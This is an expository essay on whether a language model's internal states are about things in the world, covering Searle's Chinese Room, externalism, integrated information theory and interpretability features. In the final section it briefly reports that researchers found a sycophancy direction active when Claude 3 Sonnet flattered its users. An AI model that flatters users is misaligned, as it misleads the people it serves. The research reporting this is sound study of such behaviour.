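# Whether the content of an AI system's states depends on its physical carriers or on its relations to the world

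## What it means for a machine's state to be about something

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. Sentences, maps, beliefs and photographs all have it. Suppose someone asks a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for a fact about Basel, and the program prints "The Rhine flows through Basel". Any reader takes this sentence to be about a river. But the river is in Europe, and the program is a very large collection of numbers on computers that may well be on another continent. Why are the printed words about the Rhine? And is some state of the program behind those words also about the Rhine, or do the numbers merely produce a string of letters that people know how to read?

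The question of how an internal state can be about something outside it is older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of a woman, Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. Her belief is a state inside her, but it would not be that belief unless it related her to Jospin, whom she may never have met. To explain this, philosophers have looked at the state and whatever carries it, at its relations to the outside world, and at the people who interpret it.

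### Content and what carries it

Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, introduces aboutness by example. A person's name is about that person, a curving blue stripe on a map is about a river, and the position of the needle in a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank. The name "Zeus" also counts, because it purports to stand for somebody even though Zeus does not exist. Intentionality, the usual term for aboutness, has no special tie to intentions. A plan to swim in the Rhine is about the Rhine, but so is the belief that the Rhine is cold, which is not a plan. Whether a machine's state has intentionality is therefore a separate question from whether the machine wants something.

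The content of a state or sentence is what it represents. Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, ties content to a "satisfaction condition", the condition under which the state represents accurately. The belief that the Rhine is cold is accurate if the Rhine is cold and inaccurate otherwise. Reference is a narrower notion, the relation between an expression and what it picks out. Two expressions can share a reference and differ in content. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pick out the same animals, but only the second mentions kidneys. An expression can also have content without referring to anything, as "Zeus" does.

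The vehicle, or carrier, is the structure that bears the content. On a paper map, the vehicle might be a line of blue ink, and the content is that a river follows a certain course. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warns against attributing the properties of a vehicle to its content, or those of the content to its vehicle. A dry line of ink can represent a river, and a brain state that represents heat need not be hot. This confusion is common in research on neural networks, where "feature" sometimes means a part of the network and sometimes a thing in the world that the network detects. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes both uses from the same papers.

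Egan's own example is a machine that adds. Physical states p₁ and p₂ cause a physical state p₃. One mapping, f_R, takes each physical state to the symbol it realizes, and another, f_I, takes each symbol to a number. The machine adds if the mappings always come out so that

f_I(f_R(p₃)) = f_I(f_R(p₁)) + f_I(f_R(p₂)).

Only the machine's physical states cause changes in the machine. A state may represent the number five, but the number itself has no effect on the switches. One question is why these states count as vehicles, or carriers of content, at all. Another is why the symbols have these contents and no others. A complete answer to either question can leave the other unanswered.

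A theory of what fixes a state's content must allow for misrepresentation, in which a state represents the world as it is not. A thermometer in direct sunlight may read 35 degrees when the air is at 24, and it is then wrong about the air. The theory that a state is about whatever causes it has trouble allowing for such errors. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a frog's neural state that flies usually trigger and bees sometimes trigger. On this theory, the state would be about flies-or-bees, so the frog could never mistake a bee for a fly. Correlation doesn't explain error either. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image and then reaches left for things on the right. This person's visual states carry exactly as much information about where things are as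 anyone else's, so the amount of information cannot be what makes them wrong. A theory of content must also allow for a language model's errors. If the model prints "The Rhine flows through Bern", the sentence is false, because Bern stands on the Aare. It can only be false if "the Rhine" in it is still about the Rhine and not about whichever river flows through Bern.

Franz Brentano, who brought intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, is usually credited with the thesis that all mental phenomena have it and nothing else does. A fuel gauge is a problem for this thesis, because it is about petrol but nobody thinks it has a mind. According to Speaks, the best defence is to distinguish original from derived intentionality. The gauge has its content because people built it and read it in a certain way, so its intentionality is derived from theirs. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's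 *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* treats the sentences in a book the same way, since they owe their meaning to the minds of writer and readers. A belief seems different, since Ava's belief about Jospin does not depend on anyone interpreting it.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out one difference between a language model's sentences and those in a book. When a photocopier produces a page, the text has an author who meant something by it. A language model mostly produces sentences that no particular person ever wrote, so nobody can explain their meaning by pointing to an author.

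Coelho Mollo and Millière call content that needs no interpreter "intrinsic meaning", following Stevan Harnad's 1990 paper on how symbols in a computer could come to mean anything. They say in a footnote that this notion is fully compatible with meaning that depends on the outside world. The term is misleading, because in most of philosophy an intrinsic property is one that a thing has purely because of how it is in itself. Something can depend on the world without depending on an interpreter. A mosquito bite, for example, is a mosquito bite whether or not anyone ever looks at it, but it would not be one without the mosquito. "Original" is the safer word, because it rules out dependence on interpreters and leaves dependence on the world open.

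### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. Each unit multiplies its incoming values by the weights on their connections, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, called an activation. After training, the weights stay the same, while the model computes new activations for each input.

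The network receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which is at first the same wherever the token occurs. In the transformer, the dominant design, each layer then revises the vector using other tokens in the text, through a mechanism called attention that computes how much each of them matters. The vector for "bank" in a sentence about the Rhine therefore comes to differ from the vector for "bank" in a sentence about savings. At the end, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The Rhine flows through", much of the probability might go to "Basel", "Cologne" and "Germany". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

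The weights come from training, which has two stages. In pre-training, the developers run the network over a body of text that often contains trillions of words. At each point, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the token that actually came next. The resulting network can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, the developers make it usable by training it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on judgements about which of two responses is better, where better may mean more helpful, less harmful or more accurate. In one well-known method, a second network learns from these judgements to score responses, and the developers then train the language model to produce responses that score higher.

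This account doesn't mention rivers, but that doesn't show that the model's states concern only text. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that they do because the model only predicts tokens. Next-token prediction is the objective that shaped the weights in pre-training, and post-training adds other objectives, but an objective doesn't fully describe what the resulting system does. Their point doesn't establish that any state of the model is about the Rhine, only that a description of how the model was made can't settle the question.

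### Three kinds of dependence

"Content depends on its carrier" can mean at least three things, and they are easy to run together.

One claim, the material claim, is that only some materials can have content at all. Someone who accepts it might think that nerve tissue qualifies and that silicon does not, whatever program it runs. The most famous thought experiment in this area is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding them. The material claim is about which things can have content, and doesn't explain why they have the content they do. Even if Ava's brain is made of the right material, we still need to explain why her belief is about Jospin and not about some other politician.

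The structure claim is that a carrier's internal organization determines its content. The material may not matter, since a silicon system could in principle share the relevant organization of a brain. If the claim is right, a state of the language model is about the Rhine because of its make-up and its connections to other states within the model. Someone who knew everything about the inside of the system could then in principle work out what its states were about without looking at the world.

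The usable-carrier claim, which is much more modest, is that there is no content without some carrier that the system can use. Baker and colleagues help make this precise by separating four properties an internal state may have: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a format that later processing can handle, and the system in fact uses it. A state can have some of these properties without the others. The signal leaving the retina carries information about which objects are in view, but in such a tangled form that the brain has to process it much further before acting on it. A rat's brain might hold well-formatted information about the texture of a maze's walls that doesn't help the rat find the cheese. A researcher might be able to read from a language model's activations which river a text is about, even though no later step of the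 computation uses that information to affect the output.

Many philosophers require more than usable information for a state to be about something. Millière and Buckner report that theories of content have largely converged on two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, and that information must guide what the system does. Researchers can test the second condition by altering the state and checking whether the output changes in a fitting way.

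The adding machine illustrates the reason to accept at least the modest version. Egan argues that a representation causes whatever it causes through its vehicle. The Rhine does not directly raise the probability of "Basel", so a content about the Rhine could not help produce the sentence unless the model contained a vehicle for it.

### Internal duplicates

Philosophers state the dispute over the structure claim in terms of supervenience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* explains that properties of kind A supervene on properties of kind B if any two things alike in B must also be alike in A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a painting and a perfect forgery. If the two canvases are alike down to the last particle, they must also have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, so the arrangement supervenes on the particles.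 Being a Rembrandt does not supervene on the particles, because Rembrandt painted only one of the canvases.

Content internalism is the view that content supervenes on what is inside the system, meaning that exact internal duplicates have states with the same contents. Content externalism is the view that internal duplicates can differ in content if they stand in different relations to their surroundings, as in Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet with a different liquid in place of water. Content is called narrow if all internal duplicates share it and wide if it varies with the surroundings.

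Exact duplicates of people exist only in thought experiments, but anyone can duplicate a language model's states by copying its file of weights and running it on the same input with the same random choices. Ordinary copies do not decide between internalism and externalism, because they also share a training history. A better test would be two identical sets of weights with different histories, one trained on texts about the Rhine and the other on texts by people who used "Rhine" for some other river. Internalists have to give both the same content, while externalists can say that each is about the river its own texts were about.

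Internalists can agree that a model depends on the world, since it learned everything from people who live in it. A state can have outside causes and still be internal. *Externalism About Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of cancer. Radiation from outside can cause it, but having it is still an internal condition, and a duplicate of the patient would have it too. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether the surroundings help to make the content what it is, as well as causing the state that bears it.

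The definitions also assume that we can say where the system ends. The boundary is fairly clear for a bare model, which includes its weights and activations but not users or rivers. But many current systems combine a model with a store of documents, a memory and the ability to run other programs. In a later blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a case is carried by the model, one of its modules or the whole arrangement over time, and leave the question open. Vehicle externalism is the view that carriers can lie partly outside the brain or the model. It is separate from content externalism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* notes that philosophers quite often accept one and reject the other.

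The same entry borrows an example from Donald Davidson that shows why content externalism is compatible with content needing a carrier. Sunburn exists only on the skin, but it is sunburn only if the sun caused it. An identical burn from another source would not count. Similarly, a language model's state could lie entirely within the network, have all its effects there, and still be about the Rhine because of how it relates to the river. The usable-carrier claim is compatible with externalism because it gives a necessary condition for having content, while externalists deny only that the inside of the system is sufficient to determine which content it has. The material claim is also compatible, since someone could hold that only living tissue bears content and that the tissue's surroundings determine which content it bears. Of the three claims about carriers, only the structure claim contradicts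 externalism, at least when it covers all content.

Egan's position complicates the choice between carrier and world. She holds that the physical vehicles of representation are real, and that a state must track something in the world before anyone can justifiably assign it a content. But in her view, what a state tracks is compatible with several contents. A frog's visual state could represent a fly or a small dark moving thing, and which of these a scientist should choose depends on whether the aim is to explain the frog's place in its environment or the workings of its eye. Two researchers could therefore agree on exactly which activations produced "The Rhine flows through Basel", and on everything that those activations track, and still disagree about what the activations represent.

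## Whether intentionality depends on the material a system is made of

The best-known argument associated with the material claim, that only some materials can have content, comes from the American philosopher John Searle. He argued that no program produces intentionality merely by running, whatever machine it runs on. That could be true even if the material made no difference, though people often remember it as an argument that silicon can't think. Searle then drew a further conclusion about what a machine with intentionality would need.

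### Searle's argument

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, states the argument in five propositions:

1. Certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality.
2. Running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality.
3. The brain does not produce intentionality by running a program (from 1 and 2).
4. Any mechanism that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's (from 1).
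5. Nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing programs, because the machine would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers (from 2 and 4).

Searle calls proposition 4 trivial, and it is if it means only that a machine with intentionality must be able to do whatever brains do to produce it. In *The Failures of Computationalism* (1993), he points out that an aeroplane needs a bird's power to overcome gravity but doesn't need feathers. Readers could easily take "equal causal powers" to mean something stronger, that the machine must share the brain's chemistry. Proposition 1 does not support that requirement, because even if some brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, quite different processes might be sufficient too.

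Searle accepts that Martians might have intentionality even though their brains are made of different stuff, and he compares the question to whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. In his answer to critics, he added that silicon might even replace the electrochemical basis of intentionality in a damaged brain, and that only experiments could show whether it does. However, near the end of the article he says that intentionality is as likely to depend on the biochemistry of its origins as lactation is, a comparison that none of the five propositions entails.

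### The Chinese Room

Proposition 2 rests on a thought experiment about a 1970s program, written by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but people answer "no" when asked. The program gave the same answer because it contained a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle calls strong AI held that such a program literally understands the story and explains how people understand it. Searle did not object to weak AI, which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind.

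John Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those of the first, and later a third batch, with more rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. He can identify the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story", the third "questions", and what he hands back "answers". In time the rules become so good, and he becomes so quick at following them, that nobody could distinguish his answers from a native speaker's.

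The same people also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers as any English speaker would. To an outsider, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese ones. When he answers in Chinese, he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

Searle later gave the argument a more abstract form, which Southern Illinois University Edwardsville's *Searle* sets out in steps. Programs are syntactic, meaning they operate on symbols by shape alone. Minds have semantics, meaning their states have content. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics, because the same formal system allows any number of interpretations. So programs are not sufficient for minds. This version relies heavily on how freely we can reinterpret a large system of symbols, and not on what it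 would be like to sit in the room.

The room is mainly a test of understanding, but Searle also draws a conclusion about intentionality from it. That conclusion needs an extra step, because a symbol can have content for one party even when another handles it without understanding. The slips of paper that leave the room are about hamburgers, at least for the Chinese speakers who read them. Searle agrees, but says that this content exists only in the minds of the people who write and use the program. In the terms used earlier, the content is derived, and he denies that the program adds any original content.

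### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, Searle should look for understanding in the whole system rather than in the man alone. The system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the reply holds that it understands Chinese even though the man doesn't.

Searle answers by imagining that the man memorizes the rules and the symbols and does all the work in his head, without the room. The whole system is now inside him, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because it is only a part of him.

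That inference is weak, because something can be true of a part of a man without being true of him. His kidney weighs about 150 grams, for example, but he weighs far more. Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a related point in a commentary on the article. If somebody passes in a note in Chinese asking "Do you understand Chinese?", the reply will be "yes", but if they open the door and ask the man in English, he will say "no". In Wilensky's view these answers come from two systems, one running on top of the other, and Searle wrongly concludes that neither understands Chinese because one of them doesn't. The philosopher Ned Block similarly holds that the man could, without being aware of it, be implementing a system that understands Chinese.

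Searle has a better answer, which doesn't depend on parts and wholes. He argues that the only reason offered for believing that the second system understands is that it gives the right outputs by running a program, and whether that is enough is the point in dispute. He adds that his stomach also takes inputs, gives outputs and, at some level of description, processes information, so it would understand things too if that were enough. In his 1993 paper he asks defenders of the reply to explain how the system gets from syntax to semantics when the man cannot.

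The man's ignorance doesn't show that the larger system lacks content, so the thought experiment doesn't prove proposition 2. But the systems reply only attributes the content, if there is any, to the larger system. It doesn't explain how the symbols come to be about hamburgers.

### The robot reply

The robot reply proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections with the things they are supposed to represent. The robot could see hamburgers, pick them up and perhaps cook them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links the reply to causal theories of reference, on which a word is about a thing because of a causal connection with it. This makes it the externalist reply. On this view, the room lacks a relation to the world, and no change to the program or the hardware would supply one.

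Searle first observes that anyone who gives this reply concedes his main point, because they no longer claim that running a program is enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this. He is still matching shapes by rule and still doesn't understand Chinese, so he concludes that the connections add no understanding.

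Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, objected that Searle's argument shows only that the robot has the wrong kind of causal connection. Searle replied that, however the symbol for egg foo yung is connected to egg foo yung, the man either learns from the connection what the symbol means or he doesn't. If he doesn't, the connection adds no content. If he does, the content comes from something the connection has produced in him.

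This answer assumes that a symbol has content only if somebody inside the system knows what it is connected to. Externalists have good reason to reject that assumption. Ava's belief is about Lionel Jospin even though none of her neurons knows anything about him, and she need not know which chain of newspapers and conversations connects her to him. Awareness of the connection also cannot be what gives symbols in general their content, because being aware that a symbol is connected to egg foo yung is already a state about egg foo yung, and that state would need its own explanation.

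If the robot is the candidate for having content, the man's failure to understand Chinese may also be weak evidence that it has none, because he is only one component of it. Boden (1988), in *Escaping from the Chinese Room*, objects that he plays the part of the robot's brain, and that psychologists who explain the mind in computational terms say that people understand languages by means of their brains, not that brains understand them. In the same way, a person sees a red apple, while the eye only passes on information about the light.

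Searle's case of the man in the robot shows that a causal connection is not enough by itself to give a state content, but it does not refute externalism. A photoelectric cell connects an automatic door to the people who walk up to it, and few philosophers would say that the door has beliefs about them. A theory that counted every such connection as content would also rule out misrepresentation. Externalists therefore need to explain which connections matter, and pointing to the robot's camera and arms does not explain this.

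In his 1983 book *Intentionality*, Searle assumes that outside causes matter to content only through their effects on the brain. Some form of internalism has to be right, he says, because "there isn't anything else to do the job". The same assumption lies behind proposition 1. If brain processes are sufficient for a belief with a particular content, then anyone with a duplicate of Ava's brain has a belief about Jospin. Externalists deny this. They can accept proposition 1 only if it means that brain processes are sufficient for having some content or other.

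### Programs and materials

Externalists can also accept proposition 2, but for a different reason. If internal duplicates can differ in content, neither the program nor the hardware is sufficient to fix content. Someone can therefore agree with Searle that programs do not suffice and still think that silicon is as good as nerve tissue. Content might also require a relation to the world or a history of learning.

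The argument from "programs do not suffice" to "the material matters" needs a further premise, that whatever is missing depends on the material. Searle supports this premise by comparing intentionality with biological products. He argues that a computer simulation of lactation yields no milk and a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, so we have no reason to expect simulated understanding to be understanding. Wilensky answered that whether a simulation produces the real thing depends on what it simulates, since a simulated adding machine does add even though simulated photosynthesis makes no sugar. Searle's comparison therefore helps him only if we already know that content is more like milk, which a simulation cannot produce, than like a sum, which it can.

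Searle thinks it obvious that the protein of nerve cells has the causal powers needed for intentionality and that metal and silicon lack them. Boden disputes this. She grants that brains produce intentionality, but argues that nobody can explain how being made of protein enables them to do so. By contrast, biochemists know how chlorophyll helps turn light and air into carbohydrates, so they can say which features of the molecule matter. Where neuroscientists can say something about seeing or thinking, the cells usually matter because of what they do. For example, the light-sensitive cells of the eye matter to vision because they detect light and pass signals on, and electronic devices can do at least some of that.

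This removes a reason for thinking silicon unsuitable, though it doesn't show that silicon is suitable. It also suggests that causal powers may come from how a thing is organized as much as from what it is made of. *Robot Intentionality II*, a Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi teaching page on Boden's objection, gives the example of billiards, which can't be played properly with cubes even if they are made of exactly the same material as the balls.

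In another commentary on the 1980 article, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined engineers replacing someone's brain cells one by one with chips that respond to inputs exactly as the old cells did. The person goes on talking as before, but on the view he attributes to Searle, the words would at some point stop meaning anything. Searle replied that he had no proof that chips couldn't have intentionality, and that he denied only that they would have it just because of their program. Because the replacement preserves the person's internal organization and relations to rivers, politicians and other speakers, only the material claim gives a reason to expect a change in content, while the structure claim and externalism do not.

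Neural networks might seem to escape Searle's argument, since they don't follow a rule book like Schank's program. In 1993 he offered their defenders three ways to say what a network is:

- If its computations define it, a man in a room could carry them out, and the Chinese Room applies.
- If its formal pattern of connections defines it, a gymnasium full of people could reproduce the pattern by passing messages, and Searle finds it out of the question that the gym would thereby have a brain's powers.
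- If physical features such as voltages define it, then the claim is no longer about computation and has become a guess about neurobiology.

A language model falls under the first description. Its developers define it by its weights and the arithmetic that uses them, and they move it freely between different kinds of chip. Searle's argument therefore applies to it as much as to Schank's program, but is no stronger against it. The argument gives a reason to doubt that the arithmetic alone makes any state of the model about the Rhine, but it doesn't rule out that the arithmetic does so together with the model's relations to texts and, through them, to the river.

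Boden also tries to find some content in the program itself. In her "English reply", the man in the room has to understand the English rules, and she thinks that running a program involves a minimal understanding of this kind, because a program makes things happen and is more than a list of shapes. But the man reads the rules, while a processor's circuits are built so that an instruction simply causes the next operation. Even if the instruction is about that operation, its content concerns the inside of the machine and includes nothing about hamburgers.

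Daniel Dennett raised a more radical objection to Searle, denying that even people have original intentionality in Searle's sense. He asks us to imagine someone who builds a robot to protect the capsule in which they will hibernate for several centuries. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its builder never thought of. By Searle's standard, the content of its states is only derived, since the robot exists to serve somebody else's purposes. But Dennett says that human beings came about in a similar way, as machines that help genes to survive. If the robot's origin makes its content derived, then our content is derived too, and is still real.

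This argument works against the view that an artefact's states must borrow their content just because somebody made the artefact for a purpose. It works less well against the distinction between original and borrowed content. Genes don't interpret anything, so human content could be original even if it owes a great deal to natural selection. The robot's content might then be original too. John Haugeland, quoted on the Texas A&M page, suggests looking at what a thing does with its content. A person relies on beliefs to act and cares whether they are true, while a printed sentence does neither. This difference may matter more than whether a thing is natural or artificial.

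### Whether computation is in the eye of the beholder

Searle's Chinese Room argument grants that a computer manipulates symbols by their shapes and denies only that the symbols have content. Ten years later, he decided that this conceded too much. In "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?" (1990), he argues that syntax is not a physical property of the machine. Physics deals with masses, charges and voltages, and something counts as a 0 or a 1 only if somebody treats it as one. He adds that if symbols can be assigned freely enough, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program.

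If he is right, it makes no sense to explain intentionality by computation, because a system would compute only relative to an observer who already has intentionality.

The physics of an electronic gate doesn't determine whether high or low voltage stands for 1, and the function the gate computes depends on that choice. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high when both its inputs are high and low otherwise. If high voltage stands for 1, the gate computes AND. If low voltage stands for 1, the same gate computes OR, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

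The wall is another matter. The standard reply, which David Chalmers developed in the 1990s, is that running a program takes more than a sequence of states that someone can label after the fact. Let f be a mapping from a system's physical states to the states of a program. The system runs the program only if, for every state p that the mapping covers and every input i,

f(next physical state after p and i) = next program state after f(p) and f(i).

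The condition must hold for inputs the system might have received as well as those it did. The adding machine described earlier satisfies it. Someone who presses 2 and 3 gets 5, and would have got 9 by pressing 4 and 5. One can label three successive states of a wall "2", "3" and "5", but nothing about the wall makes it true that a different start would have led to the state labelled "9". Chalmers found that even this condition is too easy to satisfy if a program state is a single unstructured item. He therefore also requires that the parts of a program state correspond to separate parts of the physical system, and that these affect one another as the program specifies. A language model requires billions of numbers to depend on one another exactly as its weights prescribe, and no wall comes close to meeting that requirement.

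So people choose the labels, but they don't choose which physical states cause which, and a computer has its causal pattern whether or not anyone is watching. This also weakens Searle's complaint that the symbols in a program have no causal powers beyond those of the machine that runs it, since a pattern of nerve impulses likewise has no powers beyond those of the neurons. The reply doesn't restore strong AI, though, because it shows that there is a fact about which programs a machine runs but leaves open whether that fact gives any of the machine's states a content. The AND gate is a reason for caution, since its one causal pattern fits two different interpretations.

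### From consciousness to content

Wilensky noticed that, in reacting to the Chinese Room, people don't much mind hearing that a computer knows something, but they resist more when told that it believes something, and most when told that it is in pain or feels rage. Yet knowing something is as much about the world as rage is. The states that people resist more seem to involve more subjective experience. Perhaps the Chinese Room makes people doubt that the system is conscious, and this leads them to doubt that its states have content.

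Some philosophers think that they should carry over. According to phenomenal intentionality theories, consciousness is what gives mental states their content, directly or indirectly. This opens another route to the material claim:

1. Original content depends on consciousness.
2. Consciousness requires a certain physical basis.
3. So original content requires that physical basis.

The conclusion follows, but both premises are controversial. Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on the biology of living things. Its recent defenders, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, argue mainly for a version of the second premise. Their arguments have consequences for content only if the first premise is also true.

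Searle accepted a form of the first premise, which he called the Connection Principle. It holds that a state can have intentional content only if it is at least potentially conscious. He included "potentially" because people have beliefs while they are asleep. Fodor and Lepore say in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that his only argument for it is that he can think of nothing else that would distinguish original intentionality from the fake kind. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad went further in his response to Searle's 1993 paper. He held that a thought means something only because there is something it is like to think it, and he accepted that this is a problem for the idea of unconscious thoughts.

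Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, is the clearest worked case for the second premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of information, which requires physical and not merely functional integration. The theory's measure of integration is Φ (phi).

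Two units, A and B, that are each on or off can illustrate integration. At every step, each copies the other's previous state. If A is now on and B is off, then A must have been off and B on. The pair's present state identifies one of four possible past states, which is 2 bits of information. If noise replaces the signals between the units, A's present state no longer carries any information about A's previous state, and the same is true of B. Both bits depended on the connection, so both were integrated. If each unit instead copies only itself, the pair's present state still identifies one past state in four. But separating the units loses no information, because each carries its own bit, so their integration is zero. Current versions of Φ are much more complicated, but they also measure what a whole does beyond what its parts do separately.

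An ordinary computer can simulate the first pair. It keeps two digits in memory, and at each step the processor reads them, swaps them and writes them back, so the digits go through the same sequence as A and B. But Φ is measured on the machine's physical parts, and neither memory cell directly changes the other, because each changes only when the processor overwrites it. A chip with two units wired directly to each other and a computer running the simulation can therefore run the same program but differ in Φ and, according to the theory, can also differ in consciousness.

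Negro (2023), in *Consciousness and Content from the Perspective of the Integrated Information Theory*, argues that they would then differ in content too. The theory describes what a conscious system experiences by its cause-effect structure, a geometrical description of how its parts constrain one another's possible past and future states. Tononi identifies the meaning of an experience with the shape of this structure. Negro thinks this answers Searle's point about syntax and semantics, because integrated information is the difference a system makes to itself and needs no interpreter, unlike information in the engineer's sense, which measures how much a message reduces an observer's uncertainty.

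If this is right, copying a language model's weights would not be enough to copy its content. The same weights could run on ordinary processors, where the theory's supporters expect very little integration, or on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the physical connections between neurons. Negro mentions neuromorphic systems as possible exceptions to the rule that integration is highest in biological brains. According to the theory, any physical system with the right causal structure is conscious, whether or not it is made of carbon or protein. The theory therefore supports the claim that hardware matters, but not that living tissue is necessary.

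The theory also has trouble with contents such as "the Rhine is cold". It is a strong form of internalism, on which the meaning of an experience depends entirely on the system's internal structure. It is hard to see how that structure could be about the Rhine and not about an exactly similar river elsewhere. The philosopher Adam Pautz has questioned how the theory explains even simpler contents, such as why an experience is as of something red and round rather than green and square.

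Negro concludes that if integrated information theory turns out to be the best theory of consciousness, that is a reason to believe that consciousness grounds content. He doesn't argue that the theory is true, and he points out that on its main rivals, content comes before consciousness. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a representation that already has content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. On that view, there could be content without consciousness, even if consciousness turned out to need living cells.

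Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, gives another argument against the indirect route. He argues that a language model could be conscious without its words having original meaning. His example is a person who copies hieroglyphs. The copyist is conscious and follows a procedure with a goal, but neither fact gives the marks a meaning that could be right or wrong about the world.

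The copyist resembles the man in the Chinese Room, who is also conscious and handles symbols that mean nothing to him. Both cases show that consciousness somewhere in a system is not enough to give content to the symbols the system produces. They don't show that a conscious system could lack content altogether, since the copyist sees shapes and has thoughts about them. A defender of phenomenal intentionality can accept the example and say that the copyist's experience is about shapes rather than pharaohs.

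Krzanowski also concludes that the apparent meaning of a language model's output is projected by its readers. This conclusion depends on his further premise that training by adjusting probabilities does not by itself make a system's states aim at truth. The copyist example can't support this premise, because the premise concerns what training does to a network. But the example does separate the question of whether a machine has experiences from the question of what connects its words to the world, which are easy to merge in discussions of conscious machines. If a language model turned out to have experiences, we would still have to ask what connects its word "Rhine" with the river.

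## Which structures in a neural network could carry content

Before asking what connects a language model's word "Rhine" with the river, one has to say which part of the model might be about the river. A model has billions of weights and computes new activations for every token, so there are many candidates. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains neural networks by their internal mechanisms, usually say they are looking for "features", a word they use in two ways.

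### Two meanings of "feature"

Some researchers use the word "feature" both for parts of a neural network, which are possible vehicles of content, and for things the network detects, which are possible contents. The philosopher Iwan Williams, in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, shows how easily writers slip from one use to the other. In a 2020 paper on image classifiers, Chris Olah and colleagues write that "Features are connected by weights", so a feature must be part of the network. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe neurons that recognize "dog related features, including heads", which are features of dogs. In a 2022 paper, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for things a network detects, such as a dog's snout, but in places they use it for directions in the network's activation space.

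Williams uses the distinction to separate the question of what a network represents from the question of which part of the network does the representing. A researcher could investigate whether a classifier represents dogs or only fluffy things by showing it a shaved poodle and a fluffy slipper, without looking inside the network. A researcher could also find a unit that responds to every dog in a set of photographs and still not know whether it represents dogs or fluffy things.

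### Units and directions

The simplest structure that could carry content is a single unit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes early work on image classifiers that seemed to find units for single attributes, such as redness or a vertical edge. In larger networks, many units respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers now think that these networks store features "in superposition", as directions that each involve many units.

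The activations of n units at one moment form a list of n numbers, which one can treat as a point in n-dimensional space. A direction is a vector d of length 1 in that space, and the dot product measures how far a state h extends along it:

h · d = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

In a space with n dimensions, at most n directions can all be exactly perpendicular to each other, but when n is in the thousands, far more can be nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore represent far more features than it has units, though the features interfere with each other somewhat.

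The best-known direction of this kind concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes how researchers found it in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to convert the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then to reconstruct the activations from that list. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. One unit responded mainly to pictures of the bridge and text about it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding activity in Claude, it began to talk about the bridge obsessively. The autoencoder is not part of Claude, so the candidate vehicle is the corresponding direction in Claude's own activations.

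A direction that people can interpret need not carry content. The same study found a direction for sycophancy, which was active when the model flattered its users. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The direction might contribute to the flattery without being about it, as adrenaline makes a person's heart race without being about the heart.

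It is also unclear how many such directions there are. One feature may split into several narrower ones depending on how researchers set up an autoencoder, and they have no principled way to choose between the results. Williams and colleagues suggest that it may be a mistake to look for a single true decomposition. Different ways of dividing up a network may suit different purposes, just as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them the body is really made of.

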